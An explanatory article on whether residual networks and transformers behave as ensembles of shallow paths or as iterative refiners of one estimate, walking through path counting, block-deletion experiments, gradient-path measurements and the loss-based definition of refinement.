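# Residual networks as ensembles of shallow paths and iterative refinement

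## What is a residual network, and what is disputed about its depth?

A residual network is a neural network in which each layer adds its output to a running sum. In older designs, each layer replaced the previous result with its own. The residual design became popular through image recognition in 2015. It made very deep networks practical, including experimental image networks with more than a thousand layers. The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, uses the residual design throughout.

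Researchers agree on the one-line equation that defines a residual network, but they disagree about what its depth does. Each layer might build on the one before, so that a hundred layers perform a hundred successive steps of computation. The layers might instead work largely in parallel, or each might slightly improve the same answer.

### The running sum

A network first turns its input, say a photograph, into a vector (a list of numbers) and then passes this vector through its layers. Each layer is a function with adjustable weights, and training sets the weights. Write y₀ for the vector at the start, yᵢ for the vector after layer i, and fᵢ for the function of layer i. In a plain network, the output of a layer replaces its input:

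yᵢ = fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)

A residual network keeps the input and adds the output to it:

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)

The first term on the right is the skip connection, which carries the old vector around the layer unchanged. The second term is the layer's update. In image networks, the function fᵢ usually contains two or three smaller layers, so people who work on them call the whole unit a "block". Block and layer both refer to the unit that takes the running sum as input and adds one output to it.

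Three such layers together give y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₁) + f₃(y₂). *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this sum with a plain network, whose final vector is, ignoring the nonlinear steps, a long product of matrices. Although the updates are added, the layers do not necessarily work independently, because f₃ takes y₂ as its input, and y₂ contains whatever layers 1 and 2 have added. Layer 3 may depend on those additions completely or hardly at all. The equation allows both, so only examining trained networks can show which happens.

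### Why plain networks were not enough

Past a certain depth, adding layers to a plain network made it worse. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks of 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The 56-layer network had the higher error even on its own training images, so overfitting could not be the reason. A 56-layer network could match the 20-layer one by copying its trained layers and having the other 36 pass their input through unchanged, but training did not reach this solution or one as good. Skip connections make this solution easy to reach, because a layer passes its input through unchanged once training has pushed its update to zero.

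The remedy also worked on a larger scale. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1000 classes, going from 18 to 34 layers raised the plain network's error from 27.94% to 28.54% but lowered the residual network's error from 27.88% to 25.03%. The residual networks had no more parameters than the plain ones.

It is less clear why the plain networks trained so badly. A common explanation is the vanishing gradient. Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that weight. For early layers, this gradient is a product of many factors and can shrink towards zero. He and colleagues thought this unlikely in their case, because their networks normalized the signal inside each layer and the gradients they measured were not vanishingly small. They guessed that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly, and left the cause for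 later work.

The 2016 follow-up tested how changes to the skip connection affect error. A residual network of 110 layers (54 blocks) reached 6.61% error on CIFAR-10. Without skip connections, its error stayed above 20%, which He and colleagues recorded as a failure. When they multiplied both the skip connection and the update by one half, the error was 12.35%. Halving at each of the 54 blocks multiplies the input's direct contribution to the final sum by 2⁻⁵⁴, making it negligible. The original design also applied a nonlinear function after each addition. He and colleagues moved this function and the normalization to the start of the block, so that only addition changes the running sum.

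### One layer of a transformer

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens so far. A transformer keeps one running sum for each token, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. At the start, an embedding table supplies a vector for each token, h₀. Layer l then changes the stream hₗ in four steps, given here as in Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*:

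1. aₗ = Attentionₗ(Norm(hₗ))
2. ĥₗ = hₗ + aₗ
3. mₗ = MLPₗ(Norm(ĥₗ))
4. hₗ₊₁ = ĥₗ + mₗ

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. Attention brings in information from the streams of earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token separately. The layer's total update is aₗ + mₗ. The MLP's input includes what attention added to the stream, so a single transformer layer already contains two steps, and the second can depend on the first.

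After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Engineers call this arrangement pre-norm because the normalization comes before each sublayer and doesn't change the stream itself. The original 2017 transformer was post-norm, meaning it normalized the stream after each addition and so rescaled it each time (*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, 2020). Pre-norm is now standard because post-norm makes training unstable, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025). A newer variant called Peri-LN, described in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), also normalizes each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream, which is still a plain sum.

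A few measures come up whenever people study these sums:

- The norm of a vector, ‖x‖, is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing the norm of an update by the norm of the stream gives the relative update size.
- The cosine similarity of two vectors, x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖), is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed, so an update with a negative value against the stream cancels part of what is there.
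- The KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), tells how far a probability distribution q is from a reference distribution p, and is zero only when the two are equal.

A forward pass is one run through all the layers to predict the next token. Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, with a new forward pass for each token.

### Three accounts of what depth does

In the traditional account, each layer builds a more abstract representation from the one below it, progressing from edges to shapes to objects. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, call this the representation view and tentatively trace it to Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 work on vision. The inventors of the residual network held a similar view, and credited a 28% relative improvement in object detection solely to their "extremely deep representations".

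Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) proposed the ensemble view in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. In this view, the network behaves like a collection of many fairly short paths that depend little on one another. Each path goes either through or around each block.

Greff and colleagues responded with the iterative refinement view, in which successive layers improve an estimate of the same quantity. They kept part of the representation view. The vectors in image networks change size at a few points, and Greff and colleagues argue that the network moves to a new level of abstraction at these points and refines its estimates in the layers between them.

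A three-layer network makes the difference concrete. Suppose it has to recognize a cat, and delete the middle layer after training. In a plain network, f₃(f₂(f₁(y₀))) becomes f₃(f₁(y₀)), so layer 3 receives the output of layer 1, a kind of input it never had in training. In a residual network, deletion means leaving out the update and letting the stream pass, so the output becomes y₁ + f₃(y₁). Subtracting this from the original output shows what has gone missing:

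f₂(y₁) + [f₃(y₂) − f₃(y₁)]

The part outside the brackets is layer 2's own update. The part inside is the difference that layer 2 made to layer 3, and the accounts disagree most about this difference.

On the representation view, layer 1 might detect edges, layer 2 combine them into ears and whiskers, and layer 3 use those to identify a cat. Without layer 2, the stream has no ear or whisker features for layer 3 to use, so the network fails.

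Now suppose, as in the ensemble view, that the three layers independently add 2, 1 and 2 points to the score for "cat". Removing the middle layer lowers the total from 5 to 4. The bracket is zero, and "cat" probably still has the highest score.

To illustrate refinement, suppose the correct score is 8 and each layer closes half of the remaining gap. Starting from 0, the score goes to 4, 6 and then 7. Without layer 2, layer 3 starts from 4 and brings the score to 6. Layer 2 added 2 points, but removing it lowers the final score by only 1, because layer 3 then has a larger error to correct and adds 2 points instead of 1, so the bracket is −1.

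Real layers will be messier than any of these, but the example shows why a deletion test that measures only the final answer cannot distinguish the ensemble view from refinement. We would expect a small loss under either view. It is more informative to measure how later layers respond to the deletion.

When Veit and colleagues ran the deletion test on trained image networks, removing any one layer from a plain 15-layer network (of the VGG type) reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to chance. Removing one block from a 110-layer residual network made no noticeable difference, except for a modest loss when the block was one that shrinks the image. This is strong evidence against the view that every layer computes a new level of representation. It is compatible with a milder view, in which one level takes several layers to compute, as Greff and colleagues acknowledge. They object that the ensemble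 view does not explain how a layer can keep working when its input changes. On the refinement view, the layer keeps working because it still receives an estimate of the same representation, though a rougher one.

The dispute has since moved to language models. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) describe several open-weight models as guessing and then refining: early layers favour common tokens, and later layers replace them with tokens that fit the context. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) compare composition, smooth step-by-step change and averaging, and argue for averaging in most layers. In their fits, the part of the prediction error that depends on depth falls roughly in proportion to 1/depth, as expected from averaging over layers with independent errors.

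That finding is not conclusive. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out other mechanisms with the same signature, and that layers may form groups with different functions, with averaging inside each group. Their categories also differ from those used in 2016. They require step-by-step change to be smooth, while refinement in Greff and colleagues' sense need not be. A series of noisy corrections to one estimate could therefore count as averaging for Liu and colleagues and as refinement for Greff and colleagues.

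### Why the length of the chain matters

The practical interest of all this lies in how long the chains of dependent steps inside a model can be. Elhage and colleagues want to reverse-engineer transformers, much as a programmer might work out source code from a compiled program. For that purpose it makes a great difference whether a behaviour comes from forty operations in sequence, each useless without the one before, or from a handful of short computations whose results add up. (Short chains need not be easy to understand, since a great many of them can run in parallel.)

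Csordás and colleagues point out that a transformer has no recurrence across its layers, so its depth limits the number of computation steps it can perform. GPT-3, with 96 layers of two sublayers each, can run at most 192 sublayers in sequence in one forward pass. Attention does not remove this limit, because a layer can read an earlier token's residual stream only as it stood at the same depth. A result from the top of the stack gets back to the bottom only when the model writes a token and reads it in again, as it does in chain of thought. If a trained model uses only short chains of sublayers, any longer sequential reasoning has to pass through written tokens, which people can see. Long chains would allow a good deal of reasoning between one token and the next without leaving any text.

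At least some behaviours also require a minimum depth. In small models made only of attention layers, Elhage and colleagues found "induction heads", attention components that search for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. These develop only in models with at least two attention layers, because one component has to mark each token with its predecessor before another can search for the mark. So layers can't be completely independent, and some chains have at least two links, which leaves a wide range between 2 and the upper limit of 192.

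## In what sense is a residual network a collection of short paths?

Veit and colleagues argue that in a residual image network of 54 blocks, the paths that matter for training go through only 5 to 17 blocks each, a much narrower range than 2 to 192 steps. To get this estimate, they first rewrote the network as a collection of paths.

### From blocks to paths

Take three blocks and write the output in terms of the input y₀ alone. Block 1 gives y₀ + f₁(y₀). Substituting this into block 2, and the result into block 3, gives

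y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

A path goes either through or around each block, so three blocks give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths from input to output. The length of a path is the number of blocks it goes through. One path has length zero, three have length one, three have length two, and one has length three. A plain network with three layers has a single path, of length three.

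A residual network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths. The number of paths of length k is C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!), the number of ways to pick k blocks out of n. Path lengths therefore follow the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in n fair coin tosses. The 110-layer network that Veit and colleagues studied has 54 blocks and therefore about 18 quadrillion paths. Their average length is 27 blocks, and more than 95% of them go through 19 to 35 blocks.

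By this count, most paths are about half as long as the network is deep, which isn't especially short. Some later work uses a similar structural figure to measure depth. *The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026), for example, gives a 34-layer residual network an "effective depth" of 18.0, just below the 19.0 of a 19-layer plain network. Such a figure is calculated from the wiring, so it doesn't show what a network has learned to do with its paths.

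### Deleting and shuffling blocks

To test whether the paths depend on one another, Veit and colleagues damaged trained networks and measured the error. They had trained the networks in the standard way, without preparing them for missing blocks. Their first test was the single deletions on CIFAR-10, which ruined the plain network but barely affected the residual one. A 66-block residual network trained on the larger ImageNet photographs gave similar results, though the blocks that shrink the image mattered more there. Veit and colleagues explain the difference between plain and residual networks by counting paths. Deleting a block leaves half of a residual network's paths intact but breaks a plain network's only path.

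They then deleted several blocks at once, chosen at random. They reasoned that an ensemble gets worse gradually as it loses members, so a residual network should too. The error did rise smoothly with the number of deleted blocks, reaching around 20% after 10 deletions.

In another test, they kept all the blocks but swapped randomly chosen pairs that worked on vectors of the same size. Swapping destroys some paths and creates others that never existed during training, in which a later block comes before an earlier one. They measured the disorder with the Kendall rank correlation, which is 1 for the original order and falls as more blocks change places. The error again rose smoothly as the disorder increased.

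Gradual decline is not peculiar to ensembles, however, and is also compatible with the refinement view of Greff and colleagues.

### Which paths carry the gradient

To train a network, a computer runs a batch of images forward through all the blocks, computes the error, and works backwards to find the gradient for every weight. On the way back, the gradient can pass each block through its function or along its skip connection, and the two contributions add up.

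Veit and colleagues measured the gradient along single paths in a trained 54-block network. They ran a batch forward through the whole network. For the backward pass, they picked k blocks at random, sent the gradient through the functions of those blocks and the skip connections of all the others, and recorded its norm at the input. They did this 1,000 times for each path length k and found that the norm fell roughly exponentially with k.

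A short path therefore carries far more gradient than a long one, but there are only 54 paths of length 1, compared with nearly 2 quadrillion of length 27. Multiplying the number of paths of each length by their average gradient gives the total gradient for that length. Almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers, since each block contains two), which make up 0.45% of all paths.

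A linear example shows where such a range can come from. Suppose the stream is a single number and every block multiplies its input by a, so that fᵢ(y) = ay. Each block then turns y into (1 + a)y, and the whole network gives

(1 + a)ⁿ y₀ = Σ C(n, k) aᵏ y₀, summed over k from 0 to n.

Each path of length k contributes aᵏ. Weighted by each length's share of the total, the mean path length is n·a/(1 + a). With a = 1, all paths count equally and the mean is n/2. With n = 54 and a = 0.27, the mean is about 11.5, and about 97% of the total comes from paths of length 5 to 17, similar to the measured result.

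The two sides of that equation describe the same network, either as 54 successive multiplications or as a sum of 2⁵⁴ contributions. So the distribution of path weights can't by itself determine which description better explains what the network does.

Another problem is that multiplying the number of paths by their average norm treats the gradients of different paths as if they all pointed the same way. If they were at right angles to one another, their squared norms would add instead, and with a = 0.27 the mean path length weighted this way would be only 3.7 blocks. So the range of 5 to 17 depends on how closely the gradients align, which Veit and colleagues did not measure.

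### Training without the long paths

As a check, Veit and colleagues trained a new network using only short paths. For each batch they picked 23 of the 54 blocks and trained just those, so the paths averaged 11.5 blocks in length. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for a network trained with all its blocks, and the difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that training does not need the long paths.

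I think the experiment supports this conclusion, though it is not quite the test it appears to be.

The 23 blocks reproduce the number of paths of each length, but not the gradient those paths carry. If the gradient shrinks as in the linear example, the paths that dominate training in a 23-block network average about 4.9 blocks, well short of 11.5. Training therefore seems to work with even shorter gradient paths than Veit and colleagues claimed. The range of 5 to 17 blocks remains untested.

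The procedure closely resembles stochastic depth, a training method that Gao Huang and colleagues proposed in 2016. Stochastic depth switches off a random subset of blocks for each batch and uses all of them at test time. In *Multi-Residual Networks*, Abdi and Nahavandi (2016) say it improves accuracy because early layers receive a stronger gradient when the network is temporarily shallower, and because the final network combines networks of different depths. *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (2017) likewise describes stochastic depth as an implicit ensemble.

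Veit and colleagues deleted single blocks from a network trained with stochastic depth and found it only slightly more robust than an ordinary one, mainly at the blocks that shrink the image. They infer that ordinary training already leaves blocks fairly independent. But an ordinary network loses so little from a single deletion that stochastic depth had hardly any room to improve on it. Deleting ten blocks would have been a more sensitive comparison.

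### How many paths survive a deletion?

Deleting d of n blocks destroys every path that goes through any of them. The fraction of paths of length x that survives is C(n − d, x)/C(n, x). For 54 blocks this gives:

| Path length | 1 block deleted | 10 blocks deleted | 20 blocks deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 9% |
| 10 | 81% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |

Veit and colleagues use this formula to explain their deletion tests. They argue that many paths of 5 to 17 blocks survive 10 deletions, so performance "only drops slightly" up to that point but drops severely by 20. However, an increase in error from about 6% to about 20% is not slight. Ten deletions also destroy two thirds of the paths of length 5 and nine tenths of those of length 10, so the formula doesn't obviously predict a small loss.

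The loss is much too large for a real ensemble, however. The network has about 24 billion paths of length 10, and 2.5 billion of them remain after the 10 deletions. If the paths voted independently, averaging over 2.5 billion of them would be practically as good as averaging over 24 billion, so the deletions would have no noticeable effect.

The likely reason is that the paths are made from the same 54 blocks. Each block lies on half of all paths, and deleting 10 removes 19% of the blocks. A tripled error looks more like the effect of losing 10 of 54 partly redundant contributions than of losing some members of an ensemble of quadrillions. Members of an ordinary ensemble also train separately, which helps their errors differ, whereas these paths share weights and train together. Veit and colleagues accept that residual networks are not strict ensembles and claim only that they behave similarly.

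### Nonlinear blocks do not split into paths

Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016), in *Wider or Deeper*, raise a more basic objection. With two blocks, the output is

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

To get four separate paths, we would have to split the last term into f₂(y₀) + f₂(f₁(y₀)). That works if f₂ is linear, but the blocks of a real network are nonlinear, so f(a + b) generally does not equal f(a) + f(b).

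For example, let y₀ = 1, f₁(y) = y and f₂(y) = max(0, 2y − 3), so that block 2 adds nothing until its input exceeds 1.5. In the actual network, block 2 receives 1 + 1 = 2 and adds 1, so the output is 3. If the paths were separate, block 2 would receive 1 on each of the two paths that pass through it and add nothing, and the four paths would sum to 2. No single path produces the missing 1, because block 2 adds it only when it receives both contributions together. Real blocks contain many thresholds of this kind, since their usual nonlinear function is the ReLU, max(0, x).

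Wu and colleagues conclude that a residual network is an ensemble whose size grows linearly with depth. A network of n blocks is exactly the sum of the input and one update per block, which makes n + 1 terms. A network of 54 blocks therefore has 55 members, and most of them are deep. The last update, f₅₄(y₅₃), can depend on all 53 earlier blocks. Dividing the network into a huge number of mostly shallower members gives only an approximate sum.

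The accuracy of the approximation depends on the trained weights. If each block responds almost linearly to what the earlier blocks add, the output is nearly a sum of separate path contributions. The objection therefore doesn't refute the deletion tests, but it means that the ensemble view needs such tests as evidence, because the equation alone can't establish it.

The same applies to transformers, as *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains. The residual stream is a sum of updates, but adding a vector v at one layer does not simply add v to the stream at later layers, because the MLPs and normalizations in between are nonlinear. One can even write a plain network as a sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the latest layer and zero on the rest.

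### A short gradient path can contain a long computation

Gradients do split exactly into paths. Let Jᵢ be the Jacobian of block i, the matrix of rates at which the block's outputs change with its inputs, and let I be the identity matrix, which stands for the skip connection. By the chain rule, the gradient across the whole network contains the product

(I + Jₙ)(I + Jₙ₋₁) … (I + J₁)

Multiplying this out gives 2ⁿ terms, one for each path. *The exploding gradient problem demystified* (2017) also bounds the terms for long paths. If every Jacobian has a norm below some p < 1, the combined norm of all terms with β or more Jacobians is at most a constant times Σ C(n, b) pᵇ, summed from b = β to n. For large enough β, this bound shrinks exponentially.

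But each Jacobian depends on the stream that its block received in the forward pass. A gradient path of length 1 may go through only block 54, but J₅₄ depends on y₅₃, which all 53 earlier blocks may have affected. Veit and colleagues always ran the forward pass through the whole network before they sampled a path. Their measurement therefore shows which paths carry the training signal, but not how many dependent steps go into a prediction.

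Wu and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the gradient vanishes after passing through one block. In a two-block network, block 1 then learns only from its direct contribution to the output, because it gets no training signal through block 2. Block 2 still receives block 1's output and can learn to use it like any preprocessed input. The forward computation therefore has two dependent steps, even though no gradient path is longer than one block.

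The retraining experiment leaves the same gap. In the forward pass, each batch passed through 23 blocks in sequence. Veit and colleagues don't say whether the finished network used all 54 blocks at test time, as a network trained with stochastic depth does. If it did, its predictions could depend on chains much longer than any it used in training.

The argument from small gradient terms also applies to networks without skip connections. *The exploding gradient problem demystified* splits each layer of a plain network into its function before training and the change that training made to it. The gradient multiplies out in the same way, and the long terms are small if training has changed the layers only a little. In one test on CIFAR-10, simple linear approximations replaced the changes in the lower layers of plain networks with 51 linear layers each. One of these networks, cut down to a depth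 of 15, still had a much lower training error than two uncut networks of other designs. The paper concludes that plain networks often behave like ensembles of even shallower networks than residual networks do.

These plain networks were deliberately hard to train and had high errors, so the comparison may not hold for plain networks with low errors. Still, it suggests that shallow gradient paths don't distinguish residual networks from plain ones. The same study also found much higher effective depths for residual networks than Veit and colleagues did, because it used a far more conservative estimate, with a cutoff of 10⁻⁶ for the contribution of long terms. Effective depth in this sense depends heavily on the cutoff.

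Residual networks may be easy to train for a reason other than their short paths. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) argues that gradients in plain networks increasingly resemble white noise as the networks get deeper, and that skip connections greatly reduce this effect.

### Formal versions of the ensemble view

In *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, Littwin and Wolf (2016) tried to derive the distribution of path lengths. They modelled the loss surface (the error as a function of all the weights) as a spin glass, a model from physics with many randomly interacting parts. In this model, paths of length r in a network of depth p have a weight proportional to C(p − 1, r − 1)βʳ, where β grows with the width of the network and the scale of its weights. For deep networks, this weight peaks at a path length that is a fraction β/(1 + β) of the depth, the same expression as in the linear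 example.

With a common weight initialization, β is below 1, so the peak lies at less than half the depth. Littwin and Wolf argue that training then increases the scale of the weights, or the scaling factors in the normalization, which shifts the peak towards longer paths. Skip connections alone therefore do not guarantee that the peak falls at short paths. In a network of depth 100, it would be near 9 for β = 0.1, near 33 for β = 0.5 and near 67 for β = 2.

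The derivation relies on assumptions that Littwin and Wolf say do not hold, such as that inputs on different paths are independent. Their evidence that the normalization factors grow comes from a 10-layer network trained to distinguish 50 artificial clusters of points. Veit and colleagues measured a network after training, when any growth had already happened, and still found mostly short gradient paths.

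A more recent attempt comes from Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*. They multiply every update by a factor λ and expand the output of n blocks in powers of λ:

R(z) = z + λ Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ F′ⱼ(z)Fᵢ(z) + terms in λ³ and higher

The first sum has one term per block, and the second has one per pair of blocks with i < j. Dherin and Munn present this as proof of the ensemble view and treat greater depth as equivalent to a larger ensemble.

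The pair terms, however, are not quite two-block paths. As Dherin and Munn note, they use F′ⱼ(z), a linear approximation of block j around the original input, instead of applying block j itself to the output of block i as Fⱼ(Fᵢ(z)). The formula is a Taylor series, which is most useful when λ is small. An ordinary residual network has λ = 1, where nothing guarantees that the higher terms are small. In the two-block example above, block 2 has a slope of zero at y₀ = 1, so the series gives 2 and again omits the extra 1. The theorem makes the ensemble view precise for networks with small, smooth updates, but it doesn't show that trained networks have such updates.

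In the accompanying experiments, networks of 100 and 1,000 blocks failed to train on CIFAR-10 without normalization when λ = 1. Dherin and Munn attribute this to the explosive growth in the number of terms. Smaller values of λ fixed the problem. At 1,000 blocks, accuracy was 81.52% with λ = 1/n and 86.82% with λ = 1/√n, compared with 88.33% for a normalized network.

If each unscaled block has a gain of about 1, the mean path length in the linear example is about 1 block for λ = 1/n and about 31 for λ = 1/√n. Almost eliminating the longer paths seems to have lowered performance by around five percentage points. Dherin and Munn also suspect that 1/n suppresses the higher terms too much. But λ also affects how quickly the blocks learn, so path length may not be the whole explanation.

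### Shallower networks with the same accuracy

If long chains of blocks contribute little, a shallower network with the same number of parameters should do as well as a deep one. Abdi and Nahavandi tested this by putting several functions side by side in each block and adding all their outputs to the stream. Functions in the same block can't use one another's results, so this design shortens the longest possible chain. The table gives the median error on CIFAR-10 over five runs:

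| Parameters | One function per block | Four functions per block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 million | 11 blocks: 7.75% | 3 blocks: 9.28% |
| 1.0 million | 33 blocks: 6.27% | 9 blocks: 6.31% |
| 1.7 million | 54 blocks: 6.02% | 14 blocks: 5.89% |

A network with 14 blocks did at least as well as one with 54, so classifying these small photographs does not require 54 dependent steps. Abdi and Nahavandi take this result as support for the ensemble view, but a 54-block network may still use long chains of blocks even if shorter ones would be enough.

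Wu and colleagues found something similar on ImageNet. Their best network had 17 blocks and clearly outperformed a 200-layer residual network. Their network was also much wider, so the comparison does not isolate depth. They chose 17 blocks with the estimate of Veit and colleagues in mind, and decided against a much shallower network because they considered an appropriate depth vital for learning good features.

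Abdi and Nahavandi's smallest networks suggest how short the chain of blocks can be on CIFAR-10 before accuracy suffers. With the total kept at 1.7 million parameters, a network with six blocks of 10 functions each had an error of 6.42%, and one with three blocks of 23 functions each had an error of 7.37%. The extra parallel functions in the three-block network did not make up for having fewer blocks in sequence.

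## What does it mean for a layer to refine an estimate?

Greff and colleagues point out that counting the paths that survive a deletion does not explain how the blocks on those paths can work with altered input. They propose that the altered input is still an estimate of the same features, only a rougher one.

This answer needs a definition of "the same features", or almost any gradual change would count as refinement. Greff and colleagues give a statistical definition. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) defines refinement by its effect on the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes.

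### Unbiased estimates of one feature

Greff and colleagues call the blocks between two changes of vector size a stage. Take one entry of the vector, and write aₖ for its value after block k of the stage and A for the value towards which it is converging. Both depend on the input image. The blocks refine a single feature if, for every k,

E[aₖ − A] = 0

where E is the average over all images. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. It may be far off for any one image, but over many images the errors cancel.

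The condition holds for block k and for block k − 1, and subtracting one from the other removes A:

E[aₖ − aₖ₋₁] = 0

In a residual network, block k's update is aₖ − aₖ₋₁, so every update must average zero over the images. Greff and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable, especially for networks with batch normalization, which centres and rescales values across a batch of images.

This requirement is weak, however. Suppose a feature averages zero over all images and a block reverses its sign. The update is −2aₖ₋₁, which also averages zero, so the block meets the requirement despite reversing the feature. To exclude such cases, we must also require the errors to shrink from block to block.

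Greff and colleagues use this extra requirement to derive the highway network, a design that Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber introduced in 2015. A highway block computes a new candidate value H and mixes it with the old value, using a gate T between 0 and 1:

aₖ = T·H + (1 − T)·aₖ₋₁

Suppose H and aₖ₋₁ are both unbiased estimates of A. A weighted sum of them is also unbiased if the weights add up to one, which is why the weights are T and 1 − T. If the two errors are independent, with variances σ²(H) and σ²(a), the mixture has the error variance

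T²σ²(H) + (1 − T)²σ²(a)

and this is smallest when

T = σ²(a) / (σ²(a) + σ²(H))

For example, if the old estimate has an error variance of 1 and the candidate has an error variance of 4, the best gate value is 0.2. The mixture then has an error variance of 0.8, which is lower than that of either estimate alone. So even a poor candidate improves the estimate if the block gives it little weight.

Rearranging the highway equation gives aₖ = aₖ₋₁ + T(H − aₖ₋₁). This is a residual block whose update moves the old estimate part of the way to the candidate, a fifth of the way in the example. An ordinary residual block has no gate, so its function must learn to subtract the right share of the old estimate.

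The gate can make a large difference. Greff and colleagues compared several kinds of layer in a small language model, placing two to four of them between a word encoder and a recurrent network. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 92.6 with plain layers, 91.3 with residual layers and 79.1 with highway layers. Greff and colleagues suggest that this task requires replacing some features completely while keeping others, which is hard to do by addition alone.

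### The evidence for unbiased estimates

To test their definition, Greff and colleagues passed 5,000 ImageNet validation images through a trained 50-layer residual network with four stages. For every block, they computed the mean and standard deviation of the estimation error aₖ − A. In the first three stages, the mean was close to zero, as the definition requires. The standard deviation fell from block to block within each stage, which they took as a sign that the estimates converge.

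The fourth stage did not fit, because its three blocks appeared to underestimate the final values. The caption of the same figure nevertheless describes the error as close to zero in all stages. Greff and colleagues interpret the misfit as a probable weak link in the architecture, but it could equally mean that the last stage does something other than refine.

The falling standard deviation is also weaker evidence than it seems. A is unknown, and Greff and colleagues do not state how they estimated it. If they used the final output of each stage, the standard deviation would fall even in a network that refines nothing. For example, if every block added an independent random number with mean zero, the value would be one random step from its final value after the second-to-last block, and two steps away after the block before that. The standard deviation of the difference would therefore fall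 towards the end of the stage.

Images that strongly activate individual features give more direct support. Greff and colleagues reproduce a 2017 example by Chu and colleagues that follows one feature through the three blocks of the first stage of a 50-layer network. After the first block, the nine image patches that activate the feature most strongly show three light sources and six shiny reflections. In later blocks, eight of the nine are reflections. The feature seems to stay the same but become more selective, as we would expect from refinement, though one feature is weak evidence about the rest of the network.

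Greff and colleagues acknowledge that a bias towards refinement does not easily explain one of their results. If batch normalization helps by keeping the average update near zero, networks should be harder to train without it. But when they removed it from their 50-layer residual network, the network reached a lower training error, while its error on new images rose from 7.17% to 9.40% (counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five).

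### Updates that lower the loss

The definition of Jastrzębski and colleagues avoids the unknown target A. Let L(h) be the loss that results from feeding the vector h straight into the network's final classifier, and let g be the gradient of L at h, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If a block adds a small update F, then

L(h + F) ≈ L(h) + F·g

Applying this to one block after another gives

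L(final) ≈ L(start) + F₁·g₁ + F₂·g₂ + … + Fₙ·gₙ

Training reduces the left-hand side, and one way to do this is to make the products on the right negative, which happens when each update points more against the gradient than along it. Each block then resembles a step of gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network, except that the block changes the vector for one image instead of the weights.

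The approximation leaves out terms that grow with the square of the update, so it holds only for small updates. To see how it can fail, take a stream with two entries and the loss L(h) = h₁² + 4h₂². At h = (2, 1), the loss is 8 and the gradient is (4, 8). Consider two updates that both point exactly against this gradient:

| Update | Size relative to the stream | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
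| (−0.05, −0.1) | 0.05 | 7 | 7.04 |
| (−2, −4) | 2 | −32 | 36 |

The small update lowers the loss by almost exactly the amount the first-order formula predicts. The large one goes far past the minimum and more than quadruples the loss. For that update, the formula predicts a negative loss, which is impossible here. The cosine similarity between update and gradient is −1 in both cases, so a negative cosine is evidence of refinement only if the update is also small.

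### What Jastrzębski and colleagues measured

Jastrzębski and colleagues measured both quantities in four kinds of residual network trained on CIFAR-10. Two were established designs: the 110-layer network that Veit and colleagues also used, and a wide network with 12 blocks. They built the other two for the study, one with 10 blocks that kept the image at the same size throughout and one with 30 blocks that shrank the image by simple averaging.

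The cosine between the update and the gradient was negative for every block in all four networks, and most negative in the later blocks. Strictly, the derivation applies only to the last stage, because the final classifier cannot take vectors from earlier stages, which differ in size. In a separate test, Jastrzębski and colleagues attached the classifier directly after each block of the last stage, and the cosine was again negative.

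In the last block of the 110-layer network, the cosine was only about −0.1, an angle of 96 degrees, so the update is almost at right angles to the gradient. The alignment is still stronger than chance, because the vectors in this stage have 4,096 entries, and an update in a random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative. The block does reduce the loss, as gradient descent would, but only about 1% of its update's squared length lies along the gradient.

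The relative size of the updates depended on the network's design. In the two purpose-built networks, the first block's update was up to twice as long as the vector it was added to, and later updates were much smaller. The two established networks showed a milder version of this pattern. They have extra layers between their stages to change the vector size, and Jastrzębski and colleagues suggest that these layers build the new representations, so the blocks don't have to. Deleting single blocks supported this explanation, because removing the first one was catastrophic in the purpose-built networks but not in the established ones.

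The first-order argument is therefore least reliable for the earliest blocks of the purpose-built networks. An update twice as long as the stream can raise the loss despite a negative cosine, as in the example above.

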